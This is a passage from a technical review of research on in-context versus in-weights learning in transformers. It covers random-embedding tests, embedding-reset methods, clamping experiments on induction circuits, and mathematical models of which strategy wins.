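Even when ICL lasts, it may not extend to new words. In the Omniglot task, a drawing of a new character passes through an image encoder trained on many other drawings, but training has never adjusted a language model's embedding of a new word. Some language models cannot even repeat a token that was rare in their training data, although repeating it does not require knowing its meaning.

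Anand and colleagues use a test to distinguish two kinds of ICL. They replace the embedding of one or more tokens with random numbers and check whether the model can still do the task. If it can, it has structural ICL, because only the structure of the sentence or task can be guiding the answer. Conditional ICL is ICL with ordinary, trained embeddings, and a model can have it and still fail the structural test.

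Anand and colleagues first ran the test on the MultiBERTs, a family of language models that learn by filling in missing words and have copies available from many points in training. For each copy, they trained their part-of-speech classifier on ordinary text and then applied it to sentences of the form *The … is …*, with random embeddings in both gaps. Accuracy rose early in the language models' training and fell to chance by the end. The middle layers showed the most structural ICL, while the first and last layers stayed near chance throughout.

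Conditional ICL declined more slowly. Anand and colleagues measured how much more accurate the classifier was at the seventh layer, where the model has used the context, than at the embeddings, where it has not. This advantage shrank during training, and faster for common words than for rare ones. They suggest this is because training updates the embeddings of common words more often.

The classifier was trained on ordinary words, so it might fail on random embeddings even if the model represents their part of speech in a different form. A second test avoids this problem by using the predictions of Pythia-1.4B, a language model that generates text one token at a time. The prompt is a syllogism: "All X are Y. All Y are Z. Therefore, all X are". The score compares the probability of the right answer, Z, with that of the wrong answer, Y.

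When ordinary letters stood for all three terms, accuracy rose to nearly 100% over training. When an untrained token replaced X, accuracy rose early and then fell below 50%, so the model came to prefer the wrong letter. The syllogism is valid whatever X stands for, and both candidate answers were familiar letters. The model could still complete the syllogism with a familiar subject but no longer with an unfamiliar one.

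### Why the ability disappears

Anand and colleagues studied the loss under controlled conditions by training a six-layer network on an artificial language of 10,000 nouns and adjectives. Each sequence presents a noun and an adjective in one of two orders, such as *dog is happy* or *is happy dog*, and then repeats one of the two words as a query. The network has to output a pattern that depends on the query's part of speech. The pattern is *happy dog dog* for the query *dog* and *happy happy happy* for the query *happy*. The network can work out the part of speech from the word order or memorise it for each word. One word in ten could be either a noun or an adjective, which mildly favoured using the context. The network never learned to use the context when no words were ambiguous.

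Structural ICL appeared early and then vanished for every distribution of word frequencies tested. It vanished even when half of the words were ambiguous and the network relied on context for the unambiguous words too. Data that strengthen conditional ICL therefore do not necessarily preserve structural ICL.

The embeddings suggest why structural ICL disappeared during ordinary training. Nouns and adjectives moved into separate groups, far from their random starting values. Structural ICL disappeared at the same time as a classifier became able to read a word's part of speech from its embedding. After that, a random embedding resembled neither group, so the later layers received an input unlike any they had learned to process.

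This also affected real words in the artificial language if they were rare enough. With a Zipf exponent of 1.5, the network memorised the common words and failed almost completely on the rarest. Its overall accuracy stayed high because the rarest words rarely appeared.

Anand and colleagues increased weight decay tenfold, from 0.01 to 0.1, but this made little or no difference to performance on rare and random tokens. This is probably because a network can keep its weights small without learning structural ICL. An L2 penalty can favour copying from the context over memorising labels, but the copying may still depend on features that only trained embeddings have, and the penalty does not expose the network to unfamiliar embeddings. The evidence is limited because the experiment tested only one increase, and weight decay in their training method is not exactly the same as the L2 penalty that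 Singh and colleagues added to the loss.

### Resetting the embeddings

Active forgetting gives the network that practice by resetting its embeddings to new random values at regular intervals. Chen, Marchisio and colleagues (2023) developed the method in *Improving Language Plasticity via Pretraining with Active Forgetting* to help adapt an English language model to other languages. A developer can adapt a model by keeping the body of the network (everything except the embeddings) and training new embeddings on text in the new language. After ordinary pretraining, this works poorly when there is little text, because the body has been trained with only one gradually changing set of embeddings.

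They trained RoBERTa-base, a 12-layer model, on English for 125,000 steps and reset the embeddings every 1,000 steps. The loss jumped after each reset and then recovered. They then adapted the model to each new language with only 5 million tokens of text and tested it on judging whether one sentence follows from another. Average accuracy across languages was 62.7%, compared with 53.3% for a model trained without resets. In English, accuracy fell slightly, from 86.1% to 85.1%. These results show that a real language model can learn despite repeated resets, but they concern how fast new embeddings can be trained, not whether the model can use an untrained embedding.

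Anand and colleagues tested resetting the embeddings during training on their artificial language. They tried resets every 100, 1,000 and 5,000 steps and chose 1,000. After enough training, the network was nearly perfect on random embeddings that were not used in training, for every distribution of word frequencies. It could also output the new words in the right pattern, because it used the same embeddings for input and output.

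The resets work because they soon erase any information stored in an embedding, while a procedure in the rest of the network survives and remains useful. The network took longer to prefer the context when the data was more skewed. At an exponent of 1.5, it quickly memorised common words again after each reset and needed almost 60,000 steps to prefer the context for them.

The drawback is again the loss of IWL. After active forgetting, a classifier could not recover any information about part of speech from the embeddings. This did not hurt performance on a task where the context always contained the answer. But a language model often has to rely on information about a word stored in its weights, because the sentence alone does not determine the word's meaning.

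### Stopping the resets

Anand and colleagues therefore introduced temporary forgetting. They reset the embeddings every *k* steps for the first *N* steps of training, then trained the network normally. In the first phase, the network has to develop a structural procedure that works on any embedding. In the second phase, it can memorise common words, while the embeddings of rare words stay close to their random starting values. The network must keep using the structural procedure for those rare words, which may prevent that procedure from fading.

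The table shows how the network handled three kinds of word when the exponent was 1.5.

| Training | Common words | Rare words | Unseen words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Correct, mainly from the weights | Mostly wrong | Wrong |
| Active forgetting | Correct, from the context | Nearly perfect | Nearly perfect |
| Temporary forgetting | Correct, mainly from the weights | Nearly perfect | Nearly perfect |

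The value of *N* determines how much the network relies on context rather than IWL for common words. A very large *N* has the same effect as active forgetting, so the network relies on context for all words. A smaller *N* leaves the network more time to memorise, so it relies more on IWL for common words. If *N* is too small, structural ICL survives only in some cases. The control is coarse, and Anand and colleagues had to search for suitable values of *k* and *N* for each distribution.

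With suitable values, the network used IWL for common words and structural ICL for the rest at every exponent of 1 or more that Anand and colleagues tested. Chan and colleagues had obtained both ICL and IWL only within a narrow range of exponents. Anand and colleagues expect the network to use context for everything at exponents below 1, because no word is common enough to be worth memorising.

A four-layer autoregressive network showed the same pattern on a version of the Omniglot task that uses learned tokens instead of drawings. Resets every 1,000 steps for the first 8,000 steps preserved structural ICL and about 90% of the usual IWL on common tokens, while the network trained with active forgetting had no IWL on those tokens.

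The "unseen" test embeddings in these results came from the same random distribution as the resets. When Anand and colleagues tried other distributions, the networks generalised partly to a bell-shaped one with a much larger mean and spread, and failed on numbers drawn evenly between 0 and 1. This limitation matters little for words that a developer adds to a model, since the developer can choose their starting values, but it matters more for an existing model's neglected tokens, whose embeddings may have drifted during training.

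### Random embeddings during fine-tuning

Both kinds of forgetting must happen during the original training, which is expensive to repeat for a large model. Anand and colleagues devised probabilistic temporary forgetting for models that are already trained. At each fine-tuning step, they replace about 10% of the tokens in the training text with random embeddings, then restore the whole embedding matrix to its original values after the step. The rest of the network learns to handle unfamiliar tokens, while the embeddings keep what they had stored.

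They fine-tuned GPT-2 large on Wikipedia sentences for 2,000 steps and tested it on the syllogisms. Accuracy rose from 2% to 92.7% when the subject was an unseen token, and fell only from 93.3% to 92.3% when it was a familiar letter. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same text left accuracy on unseen tokens well below chance. The training text contained no practice on this syllogism, so the improvement must come from a more general change in how the model handles unfamiliar tokens.

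It is less certain how general the change is. The test has one template, and only the subject is unfamiliar, so the model never has to produce an unseen token. Z is also always the last letter mentioned before the conclusion, so a model that had learned to ignore the unfamiliar token and repeat the most recent candidate would score just as well as one that followed the argument. Anand and colleagues present the result as a proof of concept.

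Chen, Wang and colleagues found no benefit from the method on tasks without random embeddings. On the Omniglot task with drawings, it left ICL at chance for all five datasets, including one on which a standard transformer reached 84%. It also did worse than ordinary fine-tuning when they trained GPT-2 on arithmetic problems. They argue that the method targets random inputs, which these tasks do not contain. Forgetting therefore seems to help a network use unfamiliar tokens, but there is little evidence that it strengthens other kinds of ICL.

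### Separate representation spaces

Regularisation and resetting leave the transformer's design unchanged, but Chen, Wang and colleagues argue that this design causes much of the conflict between ICL and IWL, because a transformer represents the query and the context in the same list of numbers. They examined the final representation of the query in networks trained on different data. In networks good at IWL, drawings of the same character clustered together, and the labels in the context had little effect on the representation. In networks good at ICL, the representation shifted with the labels, but different characters were poorly separated. Few networks both separated the characters well and shifted the representation with the labels.

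These observations fit the idea that the two kinds of information compete for space, but they don't establish it. A network that answers from its context has to reflect that context in its final layer, so the pattern could be a result of the strategy rather than its cause. Chen, Wang and colleagues also prove that a standard attention layer cannot be split exactly into a part that depends only on the context and a part that depends only on the query, but the proof doesn't show that this mixing makes ICL and IWL conflict.

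Their modified network, called CoQE, keeps the two apart until the last step. For each label, it calculates

score = ⟨*ω*, *φ*(*x*)⟩

where *φ*(*x*) is a list of numbers that an image encoder produces from the query alone, *ω* is a list that represents the label, and the brackets mean multiplying the two lists item by item and adding up the results. The network chooses the label with the highest score. ICL and IWL differ in where *ω* comes from:

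- Every label has a stored *ω*, which training adjusts. It lets the network recognise a character that does not appear in the context.
- For each label in the context, a transformer reads the examples and computes a new *ω*, which replaces the stored one for that prompt. If the context pairs character X with the label 0, the new *ω* for 0 describes X, and a query showing X then scores highest on 0.

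The stored and new versions of *ω* should give the same answer on the training data, and without intervention the new ones tended to become copies of the stored ones. Ordinary transformers drift from ICL to IWL in the same way. To prevent this, Chen, Wang and colleagues added random noise to the context-dependent scores and increased it as training went on. More noise shifted the balance toward ICL. Less noise than the default gave 82% on ICL and 95% on IWL, while the largest amount they tried gave 86% and 73%. Adding noise to a standard transformer brought no such benefit, so separating the two parts is also necessary.

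The table compares a 12-layer standard transformer with a modified network of similar size, after 100,000 steps. Chance performance is 50% for in-context learning (ICL) and close to zero for in-weights learning (IWL).

| Bursty sequences | Zipf exponent | Standard: ICL | Standard: IWL | Modified: ICL | Modified: IWL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0 | 73.1% | 4.1% | 89.2% | 81.0% |
| 90% | 1 | 84.2% | 65.1% | 90.3% | 82.0% |
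| 90% | 2 | 49.7% | 98.0% | 85.8% | 63.1% |
| 50% | 0 | 64.5% | 17.8% | 88.0% | 82.0% |
| 10% | 0 | 50.5% | 51.5% | 90.3% | 87.9% |

The modified network was better at both strategies on four of the five datasets. On the most skewed one, it gained ICL but lost about a third of the IWL. The modified network also has a larger image encoder and fewer transformer layers, so the comparison is not exact. However, a standard transformer with the same encoder and number of layers averaged 71% on IWL and stayed at chance on ICL, so the larger encoder does not explain the advantage in ICL. When token embeddings from Llama models replaced the drawings, the modified network scored between 65% and 80% on ICL, where standard transformers had stayed at chance, and its IWL remained above 93%.

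It is unknown whether this ICL would last. The ICL dipped between about 10,000 and 30,000 steps and then recovered, but the 2023 experiments that revealed that ICL can be transient ran for up to 500 times as many steps.

Chen, Wang and colleagues also adapted the design to GPT-2. They fine-tuned it on word problems preceded by sums, and blocked the question from attending directly to those sums. The test added sums made of letters, such as *L + Y = E*, and asked for the total of L pages and Y pages. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model often answered with a number from an irrelevant sum. The modified version was correct much more often. It learned problems like those in training more slowly, but eventually matched the other versions on them. They treat accuracy on these problems as a measure of IWL, which is doubtful because the sums in the prompt already contain the answers, so a model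 could solve the problems without memorising any.

The design currently requires a single-value answer and a prompt that divides cleanly into examples and a query. Ordinary text has no such division, because a language model predicts every token in turn and each token then becomes context for the next.

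## Experiments that hold parts of the circuit fixed during training

Changing the data or penalising large weights can shift the balance between in-context learning (ICL) and in-weights learning (IWL), but neither shows which parts of the network had to change. To find out, researchers have trained networks while holding parts of the induction circuit at set values, a method called clamping.

### How clamping works

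Researchers usually find out what a component does by ablating it, which means switching it off in a trained network and measuring how much worse the network performs. This shows what the network depends on after training, but not what it needed in order to learn the task, or whether it would have learned another solution without that component.

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, developed a way to intervene during training instead. They took the idea from optogenetics, a technique that lets neuroscientists switch chosen neurons on and off with light. A clamping experiment has four steps:

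1. The experimenter picks one computation in the network and decides what its result should be for each training sequence. For an induction head, the ideal result is to put all of its attention on the correct label.
2. At every training step, the network processes its sequences as usual, except that the experimenter overwrites the activations at that point (the numbers the network has just computed) with the chosen values.
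3. The errors that remain then change the rest of the weights. The rest of the network therefore learns as if the clamped part had worked perfectly from the start, or had never existed.
4. The experimenter compares the resulting loss curve with that of an ordinary run. If learning speeds up, the network was previously losing time on the part that the clamp supplied.

Researchers can also follow a circuit's development by saving checkpoints of a network during ordinary training and testing each one. Singh and colleagues compared this approach with clamping. When they gave every checkpoint a perfect attention pattern, so that the only remaining task was to copy the label, the loss still fell suddenly partway through training. When they supplied the same pattern throughout training, copying improved smoothly from the beginning. Testing checkpoints showed only when copying developed, while clamping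 showed that copying is easy to learn and develops late in an ordinary run because the other parts of the circuit are not ready.

Fixing weights is simpler than overwriting activations, but the results are harder to interpret. Two networks can encode the same information differently, depending on their random starting weights. Singh and colleagues paired an untrained second layer with a trained first layer from another run. The second layer learned much faster when both layers came from the same random start, even though all the trained first layers worked. They therefore clamped activations in their main experiments.

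### The plateau and the sudden drop

The 2024 experiments used a transformer with two attention-only layers of eight heads each. Every sequence had two image–label pairs and a query, as in the 2025 experiments, but the labels changed from sequence to sequence, so only ICL could solve the task. The images were drawings of 50 characters, one per character, and there were five labels.

The loss first fell to a long plateau at ln 2, or about 0.69. Since the loss is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability given to the correct label, *p* was about ½. The network had learned that the answer was one of the two labels in the context, but not which one. Then the loss dropped suddenly to nearly zero, and accuracy rose from 50% to 99.99%. The network also handled characters and pairs of labels that were absent from training, so it had not simply memorised the 78,400 possible training sequences.

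The induction heads formed during the drop. Olsson and colleagues had seen similar timing in language models, but the timing alone doesn't explain why the change is so abrupt or show how many heads it requires.

### Redundant heads

All eight heads in the second layer behaved like induction heads to some degree, and Head 3 was the strongest and the first to form. Ablating any other single head had almost no effect. But when Singh and colleagues ablated Head 3, the remaining seven together still reached about 98% accuracy, the same as Head 3 reached alone. Ablating one component can therefore fail to reveal its contribution when others can do the same job.

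Singh and colleagues used clamping to test whether the network needed so many heads to learn. They retrained it from the same starting values with only one second-layer head active and the other seven switched off throughout, and repeated this for each head. Every head could learn the task by itself and reached the same near-perfect accuracy. The sudden drop in loss came at a different time for each head, but always later than in the full network, so the extra heads speed up learning but aren't needed to solve the task.

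The first layer was redundant too. Three of its heads attended to the previous token and fed the second-layer heads in overlapping combinations, not fixed pairs. The other five heads also mattered, although the standard description of the induction circuit omits them. When Singh and colleagues removed those five but kept the second layer's attention patterns intact, accuracy fell to 34%, apparently because these heads help prepare the labels for copying.

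This redundancy makes it hard to remove ICL by removing heads. Deleting the strongest induction head in this small network would have changed its accuracy by about one percentage point.

### Three subcircuits

To explain the sudden drop, Singh and colleagues simplified the network to a single second-layer head, Head 3, and supplied different parts of the circuit in working order. They conclude that three subcircuits have to develop together:

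- The previous-token subcircuit, in the first layer, copies each image into the position of the label that follows it.
- The matching subcircuit, in the second layer, compares the query with those copied images and directs attention to the label beside the right one.
- The copying subcircuit, also in the second layer, turns the attended label into the network's answer.

The table shows how the loss behaved under each clamp.

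| Supplied throughout training | Left to learn | Course of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | All three subcircuits | Long plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| Attention to the previous token, in one first-layer head | Everything else | Much the same |
| Previous-token subcircuit | Matching and copying | Sharper drop, lasting about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying subcircuit | Previous-token and matching | Short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 iterations |
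| Previous-token and matching | Copying | Smooth decline from the start |
| Previous-token and copying | Matching | Nearly smooth decline |

The plateau disappears only when a single subcircuit remains to be learned. Copying is easy to learn alone, but having to learn it at the same time as the rest contributes to the delay. Earlier accounts concentrated on finding the match and treated copying as easy. The evidence is weaker for the previous-token subcircuit, because none of these clamps left it to train by itself. The clamp that supplied this subcircuit also kept the copied image separate from the label, which made the remaining task somewhat easier than in an ordinary network.

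A small mathematical model shows why several easy parts can produce a long delay. Let **a**, **b** and **c** be lists of numbers that stand for the three subcircuits, with **a**∗, **b**∗ and **c**∗ as their correct values. Training minimises

loss = ½ Σ (*a*ᵢ∗*b*ⱼ∗*c*ₖ∗ − *a*ᵢ*b*ⱼ*c*ₖ)²

where the sum runs over all combinations of entries. Because the three lists are multiplied together, the training signal for **a** is proportional to the current values of **b** and **c**. When all three are close to zero, improving one of them hardly affects the result, and the signal for each is tiny. If all three move a small distance ε away from zero, the loss changes only by an amount proportional to ε³. With two parts it would be ε², so every further part lengthens the plateau. If **b** and **c** are already correct, the signal for **a** is strong from the start, and its error shrinks by a steady proportion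 at each step.

The subcircuits also explain why some data delay ICL. Increasing the number of characters slowed the matching subcircuit but not the copying one, probably because the network had to tell more images apart. Increasing the number of labels slowed only copying. In ordinary training, the two changes looked the same because both made the loss drop later. Singh and colleagues suggest that a larger vocabulary might delay induction heads in language models by making copying harder, but they did not test this. Even in the small network, the effect of extra labels varied somewhat with the random start.

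Clamping can also produce solutions that ordinary training would not, so a clamped run may not show what a network learns without the clamp. Singh and colleagues forced a second-layer head to attend only to the wrong label. The network still learned the task, by copying both labels from the context and subtracting the wrong one. With five labels, networks did not develop this solution without the clamp.

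### How the network switches strategy

In the 2024 experiments, ICL was the only possible solution. The 2025 experiments returned to bursty data with fixed labels, where context-constrained in-weights learning (CIWL) also works and eventually replaces ICL. Singh and colleagues found that the two strategies share most of a single circuit, though they had expected two competing circuits.

Suppose the context pairs character X with label 24 and Y with 25, as in training, and the query is X. In the ICL phase, a first-layer head at the position of 24 attends to the drawing of X just before it, so that position carries information about X. A second-layer head matches the query to that information and copies 24 to the output. In the CIWL phase, the first-layer head at 24 attends to 24 itself. The second-layer head also attends from the query to the position of 24 and copies the label, but it does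 so because X had label 24 in training. It therefore copies 24 even when the context places 24 beside a different character.

The second layer thus performs nearly the same computation in both phases, and the first layer determines whether a label's position carries information about its neighbour or about the label itself. Singh and colleagues believe that in the CIWL phase the first layer converts each label into a typical representation of its character, which the second layer can compare with the query, but they could not confirm this directly.

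They tested the account by combining weights saved at different points in a single run:

- They gave every saved copy the second layer and output weights from the end of training, when the network used CIWL. Once the initial flat period was over, each copy behaved almost as before, including those in the middle of the ICL phase.
- They gave later copies the first layer from an earlier point. Those copies behaved like the network at that earlier point, so later changes in the second layer made little difference.

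Together, the tests place the switch in the first layer. Freezing that layer when ICL is at its peak might not be enough to preserve ICL, however. Singh and colleagues did not test this, since they combined layers that had already been trained and did not continue training above a frozen first layer. In a separate experiment, a one-layer network learned CIWL just as well as the two-layer network, so a second layer that was free to change might well learn to use the stored labels without the first layer's help.

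Although one layer is enough for CIWL, a two-layer network uses both of its layers. When the second layer could no longer use the first layer's output to decide where to attend, CIWL accuracy fell from 98.7% to 57.5% (chance is 50%). The network most likely adapted a two-layer circuit that was already performing ICL, rather than building CIWL separately.

### How CIWL helps ICL to form

A shared circuit might explain why ICL appears at all on data where CIWL eventually replaces it. To test this, Singh and colleagues used data with new labels in every sequence, on which a network trained normally has difficulty leaving the ln 2 plateau. They fixed the second layer and output weights at their values from the end of an ordinary bursty run and trained only the rest. ICL then emerged quickly, even though the fixed weights came from a network that had switched from ICL to CIWL.

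This fits the 2024 result, since the clamp supplies most of the matching and copying, and the first layer has much less to coordinate with. However, the bursty run had passed through an ICL phase, which might have left traces in the second layer.

Singh and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with second-layer weights from a network trained on sequences like those of the CIWL test, where ICL was no help. A new network could learn ICL with weights saved between about 9.8 million and 31.5 million sequences into that training, but not with earlier or later ones. The early weights presumably could not yet match or copy well enough to help. Singh and colleagues suggest that the late ones had become too specialised in CIWL.

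The existence of this window is good evidence that learning CIWL builds something ICL can use. The window's exact limits are less meaningful because they come from one small network and one dataset. The experiment also fixed weights rather than activations, so whether a new first layer can work with the fixed weights may depend partly on that layer's starting values.

A network does not need to learn ICL before it can develop CIWL. In another clamped run, on ordinary bursty data, Singh and colleagues prevented every first-layer head from attending to the previous token. ICL never formed, but CIWL developed on almost the same schedule as usual. This is also the clearest example of a clamp that steers a network away from ICL, though it prevents ICL entirely.

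Switching off particular heads throughout training was much less effective. In an ordinary run, three first-layer heads produced the previous-token behaviour, and ablating them in checkpoints from near the peak of ICL reduced the ICL score to chance. Singh and colleagues then retrained the network from the same starting values with those three heads off throughout. ICL still appeared, slightly later than usual, and faded a little more slowly, with other heads taking over the previous-token role. The ablation correctly identified the heads the trained network was using, but poorly predicted how the network would learn without them.

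### Cooperation and competition

Singh and colleagues call this mixture of cooperation and competition "coopetition". The strategies cooperate in the second layer, where progress towards CIWL also brings the network closer to ICL. They compete in the first layer, because a head that attends more to the label must attend less to the image before it.

They identify three conditions for temporary ICL. It must reduce the loss, which it does on bursty data. It must lie close to the route to CIWL, as the clamped runs indicate. It must also form faster than CIWL. The dataset-switching experiments showed that ICL does not emerge from bursty data once CIWL is fully developed.

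ICL therefore does best when CIWL is available but slow to develop. This may be why having many characters, with many drawings of each, favours ICL.

### A loss function for two strategies

Singh and colleagues extended the 2024 model to include both strategies. Training adjusts four lists of numbers, **a**, **b**, **c** and **d**, to minimise

L = (‖**a**∗⊗**b**∗⊗**c**∗ − **a**⊗**b**⊗**c**‖² + μ) · ‖**d**∗⊗**b**∗⊗**c**∗ − **d**⊗**b**⊗**c**‖² + α‖**a**⊗**d**‖²

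The symbol ⊗ means forming every product of one entry from each list, and ‖ ‖² means adding up the squares of the results. As before, an asterisk marks a correct value. The terms have these meanings:

- **a** stands for the first-layer behaviour that ICL needs, and **d** for the one that CIWL needs.
- **b** and **c** stand for the second-layer parts. Both strategies use them, so learning them for one also helps the other.
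- The first squared difference is the error of the ICL mechanism. Call it *E*₁.
- The second squared difference, *E*₂, is the error of the CIWL mechanism.
- μ is zero or positive and sets how much better CIWL is in the long run.
- α‖**a**⊗**d**‖² is the competition. It equals α times the size of **a** squared times the size of **d** squared, so it is zero only if one of them is absent.

The loss is therefore (*E*₁ + μ)*E*₂ plus the competition term. It multiplies the two errors because either strategy can solve the task, so when one error is small, the other matters less. In the simulations, **a** had 20 entries and **d** had 160. Longer lists take more time to learn, so ICL formed first.

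Consider the moment when ICL is complete and CIWL has not begun, with **a**, **b** and **c** correct and **d** at zero. *E*₁ is now zero and so is the competition term, which leaves

L = μ*E*₂

If μ = 0, the loss is zero. The training signal that would build **d** is proportional to *E*₁ + μ, so it is also zero. If a little of **d** had already formed, the competition term would push it back towards zero, so ICL persists.

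If μ is positive, some loss remains, and learning **d** reduces it. As **d** grows, the competition term grows with it and begins to shrink **a**. This raises the ICL error *E*₁ again, but *E*₁ is multiplied by *E*₂, so it matters less as CIWL improves. When **d** is correct, *E*₂ is zero and only the competition term is left, which reaches zero when **a** does. The loss is therefore lowest at **a** = 0 and **d** = **d**∗, where ICL has disappeared and the shared parts **b** and **c** remain.

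This calculation identifies the best end point, but training may not reach it. Singh and colleagues ran simulations from 12 random starts with α = 0.1. With μ = 0.1, the ICL error typically fell quickly and later rose, though some runs never left the initial plateau. With μ = 0, ICL formed first and remained dominant.

The simulations also showed CIWL getting briefly worse when ICL was almost complete. Singh and colleagues then rechecked the real network's loss curves and found a similar dip in CIWL performance. They do not fully understand the dip, but the model deserves more confidence for reproducing a detail they had not noticed than it would for reproducing only the pattern it was built to explain. However, they chose the competition and the long-run preference for CIWL by hand, so the model shows only what follows from those assumptions. The reason CIWL is better in the long run has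 to come from the task.

### Matching the example to the query

Under the model, ICL would last if it were both faster than CIWL and no worse in the end. ICL was already faster on bursty data, so Singh and colleagues looked for what put it at a disadvantage. CIWL links the query to a label, which is always the same, but ICL has to link the query to another drawing of the same character, which varies between contexts and may look quite different from the query.

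They removed this difficulty by making the relevant drawing in the context identical to the query. Each character still had 20 drawings across the training data, all with the same fixed label, so CIWL was no harder than before. In the two-layer network, ICL emerged and then persisted, with the Flip score approaching 1 instead of falling to 0.

The same change worked in a 12-layer transformer with feed-forward layers, trained on contexts of eight pairs as in the 2023 experiments. Three of the eight pairs showed the query's character, all using the query's exact drawing. ICL showed no sign of declining in the run with identical drawings, but the evidence is less complete than in the smaller network because ICL fades much more slowly in the larger one and had not fully faded even in the ordinary comparison run. In both networks, "persistent" means that ICL lasted as long as the researchers trained.

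This intervention answers a question that Chan and colleagues left open, whether data can make ICL last without making it the only solution. Its advantage over a penalty on large weights is that it doesn't directly weaken the stored associations. Its disadvantage is that the network never has to recognise two different drawings as the same character during training, so the ICL it preserves may be narrower, closer to finding an exact repeat than to generalising from a similar example.

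Text could be closer to the matched condition than the Omniglot task is, because a repeated word enters a language model with the same embedding every time. But many useful examples in a prompt resemble the new problem without repeating any of it, so filling a training corpus with exact repeats might strengthen literal copying and little else.

### From small circuits to language models

Clamping has so far been a research tool. It helped Singh and colleagues understand why ICL fades, and this led to a change in the data, which is the intervention a developer could use. No published study appears to have used clamping to steer ICL in a large language model.

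One obstacle is the computation required. Singh and colleagues estimate that each iteration of a clamped run takes about three times as much computation as testing a saved copy, because it has to update the network as well as run it. They hope that clamped subcircuits will learn quickly enough to make up for this. Knowing what values to give the clamped parts may be a harder problem. In the Omniglot task, the experimenter knows which label an induction head should attend to in every sequence. But ordinary text rarely has one correct pattern of attention, and a large model has many heads that could take over from the clamped ones.

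Freezing weights would avoid having to specify an attention pattern, but it does not reliably fix what that part of the network does. In *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025) trained transformers with the weights that determine attention frozen at their random starting values, and induction heads still formed. These networks scored 97% on a task of retrieving a value from a list of pairs, compared with 100% for standard transformers, and were nearly as good at predicting text. The rest of the network had learned to supply inputs that produced useful attention even through random weights. When Dong and colleagues instead froze the attention pattern, so that it no longer depended on the input, the retrieval score fell to 11%. Blocking ICL by holding part of the circuit fixed would therefore require controlling the attention pattern, as the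 2025 clamp on previous-token attention did.

Some evidence suggests that language models also reuse parts of circuits. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) tracked individual induction heads and function-vector heads through training. Function-vector heads carry a compact representation of the task that a prompt's examples demonstrate. Many of them began as induction heads and gradually changed role, but no induction heads began as function-vector heads. This only loosely resembles the reuse in the small networks, where the second-layer heads kept their role while the first layer changed around them. Yin and Steinhardt also only observed ordinary training, so their results can't show that the earlier role helped the later one develop.

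The closest larger-scale experiment changes the training loss instead of the activations. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) trained a billion-parameter language model and excluded from the loss any token that an induction circuit could have predicted. The model became much worse at repeating random sequences, but it still learned from examples on tasks where the answer must be produced instead of copied, such as naming a country's capital. So suppressing the induction circuit in language models may reduce copying without removing other kinds of ICL. Blocking the circuit in the two-layer networks removed all ICL, but their task required only matching and copying.

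## Mathematical models of which strategy wins

Small transformers tend towards in-context learning (ICL) when their training data contain many classes, and often towards in-weights learning (IWL) after long training. Several groups have built mathematical models that reproduce both tendencies. The models differ in whether the outcome depends on each strategy's accuracy, how quickly a network learns it, or a balance between its accuracy and its complexity. Each model therefore suggests a different way to change the outcome.

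### Selection by error

Bryan Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Understanding In-Context vs. In-Weight Learning*, treat a network as two predictors joined by a gate. (Stephanie Chan, a different researcher, led the 2022 Omniglot experiments.) The network's output is

prediction = α · *g* + (1 − α) · *h*

- *g* is the in-weight predictor. It ignores the context and stores a separate prediction for each possible query.
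- *h* is the in-context predictor. It averages the labels in the context and gives more weight to examples that resemble the query.
- α is the gate, a number between 0 and 1 that can differ for every input. Ideally, it is 1 when *g* has the lower expected error on new data and 0 otherwise.

The in-weight predictor *g* improves with repetition. If there are *C* possible labels and a query has appeared *n* times, the expected loss of *g* exceeds the lowest possible loss by at most about (*C* − 1)/2 · (ln *n*)/*n*, which shrinks towards zero. More training cannot reduce the error of the in-context predictor *h* below a certain minimum, because *h* always gives some weight to irrelevant examples. So if labels are predictable enough, *g* eventually predicts better than *h*.

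Suppose there are ten labels, and the network has seen one class 5 times and another 5,000 times, each always with the same label. A standard estimator that achieves the bound gives a label the probability (times seen with that label + ½)/(times seen + *C*/2). For *h*, suppose the context has eight examples that count equally, and every label gets a probability of at least 0.001.

| Predictor | Probability of the right label | Loss |
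|---|---|---|
| Weights, class seen 5 times | 55% | 0.60 |
| Weights, class seen 5,000 times | 99.9% | 0.0009 |
| Context, six of eight examples relevant | 74% | 0.30 |
| Context, no relevant example | 0.1% | 6.9 |

When six of the eight examples are relevant, the gate uses the context for the rare class and the weights for the common one. When none are relevant, it uses the weights for both, because even a poor stored guess is better than copying a wrong label. Under these assumptions, the gate switches from the context to the weights at a class's 13th appearance with six relevant examples, or at its fourth with four. A real network can focus its attention more sharply and usually memorises more slowly, so the switch would come later.

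Training gives no direct measure of error on new data, but Bryan Chan and colleagues prove that a gate doesn't need one. If each training example is new when the network predicts it, the loss on that example can serve as a test loss. A gate that adjusts to the running difference between the two strategies' losses ends up close to the ideal gate. The proof doesn't address how hard it is to learn *h*.

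They tested the model on a two-layer transformer with ten classes, five of which made up 90% of the data. Each context had one example, which came from the query's class (a relevant context) 90% of the time. To estimate how well in-context and in-weight learning could each do, they also trained one transformer on only relevant contexts and another on only irrelevant ones. They increased the training set from 64 sequences to about a million. The main transformer lost its ICL as the one trained on irrelevant contexts caught up with the one trained on relevant contexts. It lost ICL on common classes first, so for a time it used its weights for common classes and its context for rare ones.

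The model implies that a developer can preserve ICL by making memorisation less accurate. When Bryan Chan and colleagues doubled the random noise in the inputs, ICL no longer faded at any training set size they tried. Increasing the number of rare classes from 5 to 95 made ICL last longer but also made it harder to establish. A recurrent network followed the same general pattern on this simple task, although the recurrent networks in the 2022 experiments had shown no ICL.

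One result does not fit the idea that the strategy with lower error wins. On Omniglot with very noisy images, the transformer lost ICL as the data grew, even though the in-weight comparison network never became more accurate than the in-context one. Either the comparison networks were poor estimates of the two strategies, or something besides error also affects which one wins.

### Learning speed

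Other work focuses on how long a network takes to learn ICL, which the gate model leaves out. In *The mechanistic basis of data dependence and abrupt learning*, Reddy (2023) reproduced the effects of bursts, large numbers of classes and skewed frequencies in a minimal attention-only network. In *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, Nguyen and Reddy (2024) simplified the problem enough to write equations for how ICL develops while the network is also memorising.

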